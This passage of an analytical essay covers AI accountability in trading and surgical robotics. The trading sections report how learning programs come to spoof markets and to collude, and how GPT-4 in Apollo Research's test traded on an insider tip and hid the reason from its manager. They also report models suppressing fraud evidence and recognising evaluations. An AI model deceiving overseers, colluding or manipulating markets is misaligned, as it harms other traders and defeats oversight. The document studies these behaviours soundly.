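One way to separate the two explanations is to run the same orders in a market where prices respond to the order book and in one where they don't. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between the two results to measure how much a strategy gains from moving prices. Byrd reports no such comparison. His results are good evidence that the corrections reduced spoofing but weak evidence that they ended it.

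### When a market maker's program learns to manipulate

Byrd studied one learning method in one simulated market. Cartea and colleagues instead worked out conditions under which any successful learning algorithm would spoof. Their subject is a market maker, a firm that offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between its two prices. It prefers not to hold many shares, because their price might fall, or to owe many, because it might rise. In each period, its program receives

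change in wealth − α × q²,

where q is the number of shares it holds or owes and α is a number that the firm chooses. A higher α means less tolerance for risk.

The program can place a small or a large limit order, place a market order, or do nothing. None of these actions is labelled as spoofing, but Cartea and colleagues count it as spoofing when the program places a large order to buy and then an order to sell, or a large order to sell and then an order to buy.

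If the program has one Cisco share to sell and the order book is balanced, offering the share immediately gives it a 10.1% chance of selling within five seconds. Placing a large buy order first raises the chance of selling in the next five seconds to 17.7%, but there is a 10.3% chance that somebody accepts the buy order first and leaves the program with two shares. Whether the better chance of selling justifies that risk depends on α.

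Spoofing can be the best strategy if a waiting sell order is more likely to trade than a waiting buy order when the book is buy-heavy, and less likely when it is sell-heavy. Cartea and colleagues found this pattern for all six Nasdaq stocks in their tables, whether the program acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second. For each stock, there is therefore some range of α in which the most profitable strategy includes spoofing, and any algorithm that finds that strategy will spoof.

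Improving the algorithm does not prevent spoofing in this model, because spoofing isn't a malfunction. A worse algorithm might miss the opportunity to spoof. A high enough α does prevent it, because the risk of someone accepting a false order is then too great. Spoofing also becomes less attractive as the gap between the best bid and the best ask narrows. A firm would normally choose α according to how much financial risk it wants to take, so it may unknowingly decide whether its program manipulates the market.

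The program sometimes profits more if its false order is filled. It can buy shares through the large order and then quickly sell them into the buy-heavy book that the order created. In the example that Cartea and colleagues plot for Amazon, spoofing is profitable only when the program gains more from having the false order filled. A law against placing orders with the intent to cancel them does not fit these cases well, although other traders are misled either way.

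The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It assumes that a large order always tilts the book. If the order sometimes fails to do so, it must still succeed at least half to four-fifths of the time for the conditions to hold for most of the stocks, and at least four-fifths of the time, sometimes nearly always, for Cisco and Intel. Nandi and colleagues also caution that orders not meant to trade may move prices less than genuine ones do. The program also faces no fine. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) treats the law as a penalty rather than a constraint. Its modelled trader weighs the gains from spoofing against the expected fine, and spoofs less as the fine rises.

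A second learning program can make matters worse. When Cartea and colleagues simulated two market-making programs that kept learning as they traded, the programs learned to coordinate. Either each exploited the tilt the other had created, or one let the other exploit it and avoided sending orders that would cancel its effect. Neither program could see how many shares the other held or communicate with it.

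### Cartel profits without a cartel

Programs can also raise their profits together without misleading anyone. Suppose two traders both know what a share is really worth. The harder they trade on that knowledge, the faster the price moves towards that value, and the less they earn on each share. Together they would earn the most if both held back. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses the standard model, in which two traders acting as a cartel would each trade about a quarter less than they would as competitors and earn 12.5% more, at the expense of the people on the other side of their trades.

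When traders all hold back, each is tempted to trade harder and take a larger share. Human cartels deal with this by punishing members who cheat. Competition law targets agreements between people, so it may not cover two programs that hold back without one. According to Tran and Yu, Winston Dou and colleagues had already found cartel-like outcomes among trading programs trained by reinforcement learning.

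Tran and Yu asked whether punishment sustained such outcomes. They copied a running market, forced one program in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared the other program's reaction with what it did in the original. Both markets used the same random numbers, so any difference came from the cheating.

Q-learning programs that set the prices of goods punished price cuts. When one firm cut its price, its rival responded in the next period with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first firm lost money overall. Similar programs that traded shares went 86% of the way from competitive trading to a cartel, but when one cheated, its rival didn't react and the cheater gained overall. A program that gave no weight to future periods, and so couldn't be deterred by punishment, restrained its trading even more.

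The cause was a flaw in how the programs learned. Random price movements sometimes made a bold trade look bad, and the programs then stopped trying bold trades, including those that would have been profitable. The effect disappeared with a learning rule that also updates the program's estimates for actions it did not take. In a market with little random movement, Tran and Yu found some reaction to cheating, but cheating was still profitable.

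A regulator could break up an enforced cartel by interfering with the punishment, but that would do nothing here because there was no punishment. A developer could fix the problem by changing the learning rule, though a firm earning extra profits from a flaw has little reason to look for it.

Tran and Yu also prompted language models to trade without training them in the market, and the results varied by model. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. GPT-5.4-nano restricted its trading even more than a cartel would, apparently because it followed a crude rule of thumb, and earned slightly less than it would have by competing.

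Language models that can talk to one another may collude more directly. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models traded in a simulated auction and could exchange messages. OpenAI's o3 then scored the record of each game for illegality out of ten. The share of games scoring seven or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36%. These models are now out of date, and o3 was also one of the players it scored, at 51%. But written messages arranging a price are at least evidence of an agreement, which a prosecutor would not have against the Q-learners, since they exchange no messages.

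### An insider tip

A program can learn to spoof without any information that spoofing is forbidden. Insider trading by a language model raises a different problem, because the model was trained on text about the law and can receive instructions about it.

In Apollo Research's *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), GPT-4 acted as an autonomous stock trader in a simulated firm. It received an insider tip about a lucrative trade and acted on it, although it had been told that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported to its manager, it consistently hid the real reason for the trade. Nobody had instructed or trained it to deceive. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for this kind of behaviour, believed this was the first demonstration of such deception by a model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest.

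The researchers also varied the test. They removed the private notepad where the model wrote out its reasoning, added instructions meant to prevent misconduct, and changed how much pressure the model was under and how likely it seemed that the model would be caught.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which compares AI systems with human employees who betray their organisations, warns against assuming that GPT-4 intended to deceive in the way a person would. The prompts suggested that management disapproved of insider trading, but GPT-4's goal was to make money. Most people would see at once that they had better do what management says, but a language model might not. This plausibly explains why GPT-4 made the trade, but it explains less well why its report left out the tip, since a model that disregarded management's disapproval would have had no reason to omit it. GPT-4 might have been imitating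 insider traders in its training texts, which would not require any intention but would mislead the manager just as much.

The result also depended on details. Claudia Biancotti, a researcher at the Bank of Italy, described failed attempts to reproduce the first part of the experiment, in which the model makes the trade. She and her colleagues later succeeded in a related study, *Chat Bankman-Fried*, which tested whether models would abandon basic principles of financial ethics and regulation, but not whether they would deceive. OpenAI's o1-preview seemed to have stronger safeguards than the other models.

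More recent models still fail some tests of this kind. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) put 16 of them in situations where a company's interests conflicted with the law, and most suppressed evidence of fraud, although some resisted. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 went against its managers' stated wishes in order to make money for the firm, whereas a model that hides a fraud for its employer is arguably too loyal, like the AI henchman that O'Keefe and his co-authors worry about. Instructions from management could help with the first problem, but management may be the source of the second.

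Researchers still use the original scenario. *When Agents Collude* (2026), which tries to train such behaviour out of groups of models, places an agent at a trading firm called WhiteStone, where it must decide whether to buy shares in a company called LING and what to tell its manager, Amy. Another model reads the agent's reasoning and action, and counts a run as misconduct only if the agent buys. This is sensible, because an agent that considers using the tip but doesn't buy has broken no rule. But a scenario that has been public since 2023 is a poor test of a new model, which may well have been trained on descriptions of it. Apollo Research itself reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognized when it was being evaluated.

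In July 2026, Apollo Research said that visible misbehaviour was falling in the leading models. It also found that the reinforcement learning that developers use on their products makes models more inclined to seek whatever they believe the grader rewards. If so, a model might refuse the insider trade in a test because it expects the grader to disapprove, and its refusal would be weak evidence of what it would do if it believed that only profit counted.

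### Newer models in a simulated market

Nandi and colleagues tested a more ordinary situation, in which a language model has a legitimate trading job and nobody tempts it. They ran 1,680 sessions in a simulated market, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each session, the model had to buy a set quantity cheaply or act as a market maker for 12 minutes. It received the order book once a minute and replied with its orders. Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about conduct, and some sessions had checks that could reject an order before it reached the market.

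A separate set of rules flagged possible spoofing and other misconduct. Every alert was for a self-match, in which the model's new order traded against one of its own waiting orders. People do this deliberately to create a false impression of activity, but a market maker that loses track of its orders can also do it by accident. None of the alerts came from the buying task. Sonnet matched its own orders in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without checks or a reminder. Haiku did so in 3 of its 240 market-making sessions without checks.

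The checks stopped all self-matches by rejecting any order that would have caused one. They also reduced Sonnet's "two-sided fills" by about 15%. This is the smaller of the quantities bought and sold, and it measures how much of a market maker's job gets done. The reduction came mainly from other checks. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on how many different prices it could quote, and only 16 would have caused self-matches. A firm that wanted only to prevent self-matches could probably do so with a much smaller loss of two-sided fills.

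The reminder reduced the number of sessions in which Sonnet had self-matches from 10 in 30 to 2, with no detectable drop in its trading. The reminder made Haiku trade less without any detectable benefit, though it had hardly any self-matches to prevent.

The absence of alerts doesn't necessarily show that an agent behaves well. One rule raised an alert when a trader's cancelled orders on one side added up to three times the normal volume at the best price, but one check stopped the trader from ever having more than twice the normal volume waiting. With the check on, the alert could never go off, whatever the agent was trying to do, so a firm that reported "no alerts" would only be describing the effect of its check.

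The study gives some reassurance about these two models, but it does not contradict Byrd's findings. Haiku and Sonnet had not learned to trade by trial and error in this market, and they made only about a dozen decisions in each session. Byrd's program had ten full trading days to learn what made money. If a firm trained a language model on its trading profits, the situation would be closer to Byrd's experiment than to this one.

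Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy that would evade the rules. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection, though they tried only one prompt and one model. The refusals did not protect the market, because ordinary search programs, which cannot refuse, found patterns of orders that the rules missed. A detector trained on examples of such patterns caught all 2,400 sessions they tested it on, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker. Its training examples came from the same family of strategies that the searches drew on, so it might do worse against unfamiliar ones.

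### Controls the law already requires

Trading firms already have to use runtime checks. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. Cartea and colleagues note that developers of trading algorithms must also register as securities traders, which makes them personally subject to the rules on trading. In the European Union, a regulation called RTS 6 requires firms to test that their algorithms don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Firms must also limit the price and size of orders and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

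Limits like these suit faults that show up in a single order or in a firm's total exposure, such as an extra zero or a program that keeps buying. They would do much less to stop Byrd's program, because its purchases were of a fixed size and its waiting orders would have passed any limit set high enough for an honest trader of the same size. A lower limit on waiting orders would reduce what spoofing can earn, but Sonnet's results show that limits can also hinder a legitimate market maker.

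A requirement to test algorithms for unintended behaviour addresses the problem more directly, but its value depends heavily on the test. The obvious method is to run the program on recorded prices from past trading days. The traders in those records cannot react to a false order, so spoofing would earn nothing, and a program could pass the test and then learn to spoof in live trading. Byrd used a simulated market so that the other traders could respond. He recommends that regulators encourage or require firms to train their programs with several detectors for different kinds of misconduct. That would leave fewer gaps than a single detector, but each one could add false alarms, and training would still reward any profitable misconduct that they all miss. A firm following his advice should therefore also check its program with a detector that was not used in training.

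## Surgical robots and control shared between machine, surgeon and maker

Surgical robots work more slowly than trading programs, which send orders too quickly for anyone to approve each one, and nearly always have a surgeon at the controls or beside the patient. The maker, the hospital and the regulator all rely on that surgeon to catch the robot's mistakes, but how many the surgeon can catch depends on how much of the operation the robot performs.

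### Levels of surgical autonomy

In most robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the robot remotely. Surgeons used the da Vinci robot about 3.15 million times in 2025, according to its maker, steering every movement of the instruments from a console. Some other robots do more by themselves. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, and rated each on a five-level scale of autonomy. None reached the top two levels, which *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes as performing complete procedures with minimal human intervention and with no human involvement.

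| Level | What the machine does | Example | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Carries out the surgeon's movements | Da Vinci | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs a preprogrammed action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet along a planned map | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the particular patient and carries it out while the surgeon watches | TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants | 3 |
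| 4. High autonomy | Performs a complete procedure with minimal intervention | None | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs surgery with no human involved | None | 0 |

Experts disagree about how autonomous some machines are. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone-milling robots at level 4, along with the lasers that reshape a cornea once the surgeon has set the parameters and positioned the eye. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a more informative approach from an international technical report, which is to identify who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. TSolution One generates the plan and mills the bone, while the surgeon approves the plan and monitors the milling. With the da Vinci, the surgeon does everything except physically hold the instruments.

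A machine's appearance is a poor guide to its level. In 2026, humanoid robots removed the gallbladders of two live pigs, but *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports that a senior surgeon controlled them from a console throughout, which makes them level 1.

The FDA calls all these machines "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that a surgeon directly and continuously controls them. Lee and colleagues explain that, under this definition, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. The definition fits the da Vinci much better than it fits a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches a monitor.

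### Limits on what the robot may do

A no-go zone is a region that an instrument may not enter, such as a margin around an artery. The robot enforces it by comparing the instrument's position with a map of the patient, so the zone protects the artery only if the map is accurate. Bone is easier to map than soft tissue because it keeps its shape and a surgeon can clamp it in place. During the pig operations, breathing and a slight drift in the robots' bases moved even the points where the instruments entered the body.

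A force limit caps how hard an instrument may push or pull. A low cap protects fragile tissue, but surgeons often have to pull tissue taut to cut it, so a cap that is too low makes the operation impossible.

The choices behind such limits are unusually easy to see in a robot that removes the appendix from rabbits, described in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). A policy trained on recordings of surgeons moves two robot arms that hold ordinary keyhole instruments. The policy can also switch on the electric current that cuts the tissue, but only if five conditions hold: its signal is above a threshold, it has requested current twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument are closed, the system is armed, and a human operator's safety lock permits it. The robot aborts if an instrument's shaft strays more than 5 mm from its entry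 point into the body. Another check stops an arm that nears its joint limits, and the surgeon can take over at any moment.

None of these runtime checks tests whether the tissue between the jaws is the appendix, so the instrument can burn the wrong tissue even when the shaft is where it should be.

The robot also has a speed limit of 50 mm per second, although the surgeons who provided the recordings sometimes moved at 110. Yee and colleagues measured a delay of 85 milliseconds before an arm responds to a command. If a command to stop takes as long, an instrument at the speed limit travels another 4 mm before it begins to slow, and one moving at the surgeons' top speed travels 9 mm. A slower robot damages less tissue when something goes wrong, but it keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer.

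Safety can also conflict with doing the job. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator, counting a run as failed if the shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the entry point. They realised that selecting for safety alone would mean choosing a robot that did nothing. One cautious design failed in only 6% of runs but never closed its jaws on tissue. They chose a design that failed in 19% of runs and completed the approach to the cut in the other 81%.

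They also found that accuracy in copying surgeons was a bad guide to safety. As they let more of the vision software adapt to the recordings, the average copying error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, while failures rose from 6% to 69%. A team that tested only against recordings would have picked the most dangerous version in that series.

Before the robot touched a live animal, its software had to pass further tests on recordings it had not processed before. The researchers set a maximum error rate of 0.05 for switching on the current when it should be off, and 0.30 for leaving it off when it should be on. The actual rates were 0.019 and 0.032. The sixfold difference between the limits makes sense because a surgeon can repeat a missed cut but cannot undo a burn. Choosing the limits is still a judgement about harm, much like choosing the thresholds for the delivery robot.

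When any of these limits is breached, the robot usually stops and hands control back to the surgeon. This works well before the first cut but less well when an instrument is holding a bleeding vessel closed, because the surgeon may need time to work out what the robot was doing.

### What robots have done on tissue, animals and patients

In the best-known recent experiment, *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins University split the work between two policies. One generates instructions in ordinary language based on the scene, including corrections after errors, and the other turns each instruction into movements. The robot had to find the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, place clips on them and cut between the clips, a sequence of 17 tasks according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*. It succeeded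 on all eight pig gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training. It was slower than a human surgeon, but its results were comparable to an expert's.

Some press coverage made this sound like a complete operation. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* quotes a team member who called it "really a full procedure", but also describes it as a "full phase" of gallbladder removal. Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy", and *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* mentions routine help from humans. The organs were outside any living body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

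Eight successes in eight procedures is also a small sample. A robot that failed three times in ten would still complete eight gallbladder removals in a row about 6% of the time. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. Self-correction is encouraging if the mistake was a missed grip, but it cannot reverse a cut through the wrong duct.

In 2022, an earlier Johns Hopkins robot called STAR joined two ends of a live pig's intestine, but it needed marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, according to The Robot Report. The rabbit experiment combined a learned policy, living tissue and electric cutting, which Yee and colleagues believe nobody had done before. They trained the policy on 849 recordings from four rabbits and tried it on four others in a single day.

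The system removed the appendix in three of the four rabbits. In each of these three, the policy was in control for between 15 and 34 seconds, including 3 to 5 seconds of cutting with the current on. The shafts stayed within 0.84 mm of their entry points under its control, and every breach of the 5 mm limit that day happened while a person was steering. In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over an arm in an awkward position. The joint check stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

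The surgeon also told the robot when to move to the next phase of the operation. Software was supposed to do this from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. Yee and colleagues therefore do not claim full autonomy. They did not compare the robot with surgeons doing the same operation, and four animals are too few to reveal an uncommon failure.

None of these experiments involved a human patient. Lee and colleagues and *Surgery 4.0* describe autonomous machines that are used on patients. These mostly carry out a plan that a surgeon has checked in advance, on bone, the eye or another target that stays fairly still. Axel Krieger, one of SRT-H's developers, told Science Friday in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the aim is for a surgeon always to supervise.

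### Injuries and what the reports can show

Software can contribute to an injury without moving an instrument. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation into devices such as the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The system had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The agency has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025.

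Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong position. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both sued, claiming that the AI contributed. One suit alleges that the company that sold the system aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. The company denies the claims, and its current owner says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link. Reuters could not verify the allegations, partly because a court order keeps some records confidential.

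The rise in reports does not show that AI made the device more dangerous. Reports went from eight in three years to 100 in about four, about a ninefold increase in the yearly rate. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation did not change, but the published figures don't include the number of operations. Reports may also become more common because people have heard about a problem, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident.

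An accurate report of an injury does not establish its cause. Surgeons can injure arteries without using a navigation system. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, so his technique, the patients' anatomy and the software are all possible causes, alone or together. To distinguish between them, investigators would need a record of the position the screen displayed, evidence of where the instrument actually was, and ideally injury rates for similar operations with and without the software.

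The FDA cautions that these reports alone can't be used to assign blame. Reuters counted at least 1,401 filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products, but only 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Recalls are firmer evidence that a device had a fault, though they don't prove that the AI was at fault or that anyone was hurt. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

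### What surgeon, hospital and maker each owe the patient

The law is fairly clear when the surgeon steers every movement of the robot. In *Trusting Robots*, a chapter on Swiss criminal law, De Snaijer explains that the arms of a da Vinci are treated as an extension of the surgeon's hands. The surgeon owes the same care as with a scalpel and must also know how to use the machine. One surgeon she cites says it takes 15 operations at the console to become familiar with it and another 50 to operate it correctly. Surgeons must also be able to finish without the robot. Anyone who takes on an operation they cannot handle is negligent for starting it.

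When the robot carries out a plan alone, the surgeon's duties change: the surgeon must plan and program the operation correctly, watch the robot and intervene if harm seems likely. But the surgeon is not negligent if a careful surgeon in the same position could not have regained control in time. A robot that cuts healthy tissue within a tenth of a second may therefore injure a patient without the surgeon being at fault.

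A robot's warnings also create duties for the surgeon. A surgeon who ignores an alert through inattention, or because they do not understand it, is negligent. A surgeon who thinks the alert is wrong may override it but needs a documented reason. De Snaijer expects that once a robot is reliable enough, ignoring its advice will usually be negligent. Surgeons could then be blamed for following incorrect advice as well as for ignoring correct advice, and they may not know during the operation whether the advice is correct.

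The hospital decides which robot to buy, who may use it and how often someone checks it. De Snaijer notes that if an accident happens because nobody serviced the robot, the person responsible for maintenance could face criminal charges. The person who drew up the rota also bears some responsibility when a surgeon has to supervise two robots in different rooms, because the surgeon can't watch both.

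The maker has to supply a machine that works and warn about its risks. In the United States, the learned intermediary doctrine limits what a patient can recover from a maker that has adequately informed the doctor of those risks, on the theory that the doctor can weigh them for each patient. This is reasonable for a warning such as "do not use on patients with a pacemaker", which a surgeon can act on. It is much less reasonable for "the displayed position may be inaccurate", because the surgeon still can't tell when the display is wrong. The hospital also needs the maker's warnings, because it has to decide which surgeons have enough training. Whether a patient can also sue the maker over a defect depends on product-liability law.

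### The Swiss principle of trust

Under a Swiss doctrine called the principle of trust, which comes from road traffic law, people who share a risky task may assume that the others will act with care unless there are concrete signs that they won't. A surgeon can therefore rely on the anaesthetist to manage the anaesthetic, and is responsible mainly for the surgery. The surgeon must also select, instruct and monitor nurses and assistants, but does not have to monitor them constantly.

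No Swiss statute or court decision expressly addresses whether a surgeon may trust a robot in this way. De Snaijer thinks it is safe to assume that a surgeon may not, because courts have applied the principle only to people and a robot cannot be criminally responsible. Prosecutors can charge an anaesthetist for a careless mistake, but they may have nobody to charge if a robot makes a mistake and the surgeon was entitled to trust it.

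She thinks the result is unfair to surgeons. Checking every movement takes superhuman attention and defeats the purpose of a machine that hospitals buy for its speed and precision. She proposes that surgeons be allowed to trust a robot once a competent authority has certified it as safe, and be required to distrust it until then. Even with a certified robot, they would have to review its plan and respond to signs of trouble.

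The proposal is sensible for a robot that mills bone the same way every time, but it depends on what certification involves. Only 19 of the 49 robots that the FDA cleared had data from clinical tests, and most reached the market because they were substantially equivalent to an existing device. TruDi received new software after three years on sale, so a surgeon's trust in the original product might not have been justified for the updated one. De Snaijer limits her argument to robots that still depend on human commands and are not fully self-learning.

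Certification also doesn't remove the obstacle to courts extending the principle to robots. Trust between colleagues limits one person's duties partly because another person has taken on the rest. If a certificate relieves the surgeon of checking each movement, someone else, most plausibly the maker, should be responsible for the unchecked movements.

### Whom the public blames

The iRobotSurgeon survey asked 2,191 people in 78 countries to name the party most responsible for harm to a patient. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022) reports the answers to its five invented scenarios:

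| Scenario | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely cuts a major blood vessel and cannot stop the bleeding | Surgeon, 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope gives the wrong position for a vessel, and the surgeon cuts it | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A supervised robot misplaces a screw in the spine, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
| A supervised robot replaces a hip exactly as planned, but the patient's pain gets worse | Surgeon, 45.6% |
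| A robot performs a cancer operation that it devised itself and cannot manage a complication | Manufacturer, 36.7% |

In the cancer scenario, another 33.4% chose the surgeon and 23.3% the hospital, so respondents agreed least about the most autonomous machine. In the telescope scenario, which closely resembles the allegations about TruDi, most respondents blamed the manufacturer even though a surgeon made the cut.

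The scenarios give weaker support than the researchers suggest for their conclusion that people blame surgeons even when the surgeons had no part in the decisions. In the hip scenario, the surgeon had recommended an operation that went as planned but left the patient worse off, so respondents could reasonably ask whether the recommendation was a mistake. In the cancer scenario, the surgeon referred the patient to a treatment that clinical trials had found better, and a third of respondents still blamed the surgeon. This is some evidence of bias, but respondents may also have assumed that the surgeon was supervising.

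Survey respondents also had to choose one party. Some who picked "other" wrote that several parties shared responsibility, and others who named one party may have thought the same. The scenarios differ in the type of harm as well as in the robot's autonomy, so they cannot show how much of the change in blame comes from autonomy. The respondents came through social networks and a website that paid them a dollar each, and do not represent any country's public.

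### Whether a supervisor secures responsibility

Makers and regulators often treat a human supervisor as the answer to worries about responsibility, since the supervisor can prevent some harm and answer for any that still occurs. But a person with little control over a complex system can end up taking the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

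The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is the usual example, though an imperfect one. The car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not predict her path correctly. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it waited another second before acting, a delay Uber had programmed to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

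The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a view of the road, so it was fair to hold her responsible for not watching the road. The board also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

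Having a supervisor therefore gave prosecutors someone at fault to charge, but it did not ensure that the people who had designed her job and switched off the brakes were held responsible for their part.

A supervisor can fairly share the blame only if he or she had enough time to act, enough information to see that action was needed, and the power to make a difference. The shore operator in the hypothetical collision at sea had information but no power once the connection dropped. If the allegations about TruDi are true, more authority over the machine would not have helped those surgeons, who could have stopped at any moment but had no reason to because the screen showed the instrument in a safe place.

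A supervising surgeon may also have too little time to intervene, which is easier to overlook. At the rabbit robot's speed limit, an instrument moves 25 mm in the half-second that an alert person might need to react, far more than a no-go zone's margin of a few millimetres. A surgeon who has watched a hundred faultless operations may need longer. Hospitals could test whether surgeons react in time by inserting rare faults into simulated operations and counting how many they catch. If most competent surgeons miss a certain fault, it would be unfair to blame a surgeon who misses it in a real operation, and the hospital should not rely on supervision to guard against it.

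The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Deployers, such as hospitals, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules address information and power fairly directly, but do not specify how much time a supervisor must have. They also do not apply yet, because an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which should include most surgical robots that use AI.

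A designer can often give a supervisor more time by asking for approval before an irreversible act than by offering a stop button during it. In the rabbit experiment, the surgeon had to press a key before the robot moved on to the cut, and could first look at what the jaws were holding. The researchers resorted to the key press because the software meant to recognise the phases had failed, not because they had planned it as a safeguard. A version with working software would remove the pause unless somebody decided to keep it.

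## Moral responsibility for harm that no one intended or foresaw

A supervisor who had the time, information and power to stop a robot can fairly take some of the blame for what it did. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over cases in which nobody had all three.

Suppose a trading firm trains a program by reinforcement learning and takes more care than most firms would. It caps the size of the program's orders, trains it against a spoofing detector, and runs it for a month in a simulated market where other traders react to what it does. A junior trader watches its alerts. In its third month of live trading, the program, which is still learning, starts placing and cancelling small orders in a pattern the detector misses. It earns $200,000, and other traders lose $3 million before anyone at the firm notices. Nobody at the firm intended or foresaw this, but the traders who lost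 money may still ask who is responsible.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is morally responsible when an autonomous system causes harm that no one intended or foresaw. He begins with ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do in normal use, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that. People know what candles do without a manual, so someone who burns down their own house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that.

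He argues that this division fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. He imagines lifts in an office tower that learn the building's traffic patterns. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it cannot predict what the lifts will do on a particular afternoon, because they have changed their own settings since delivery. A better programmer could not have removed the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes in order to learn.

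In outline, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some harms that learning machines do, neither the makers nor the users had that control and foresight.
3. The machine cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for those harms.

Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm and with a 20-minute signal delay, society bears the loss and blames no one. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common in areas where people are unwilling to do without the machines.

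Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. That would help if powerful companies were avoiding responsibility they really have. It would do less to solve the problem in his original paper, which was that no one is responsible for some harms.

### Killer robots and the wish to punish

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It makes no targeting error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns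 will in any case make choices they did not predict. He thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the aircraft out, as an artillery officer does by firing, but the aircraft, unlike a shell, chooses its own targets. Sparrow also finds it hard to take seriously the idea of putting the machine on trial.

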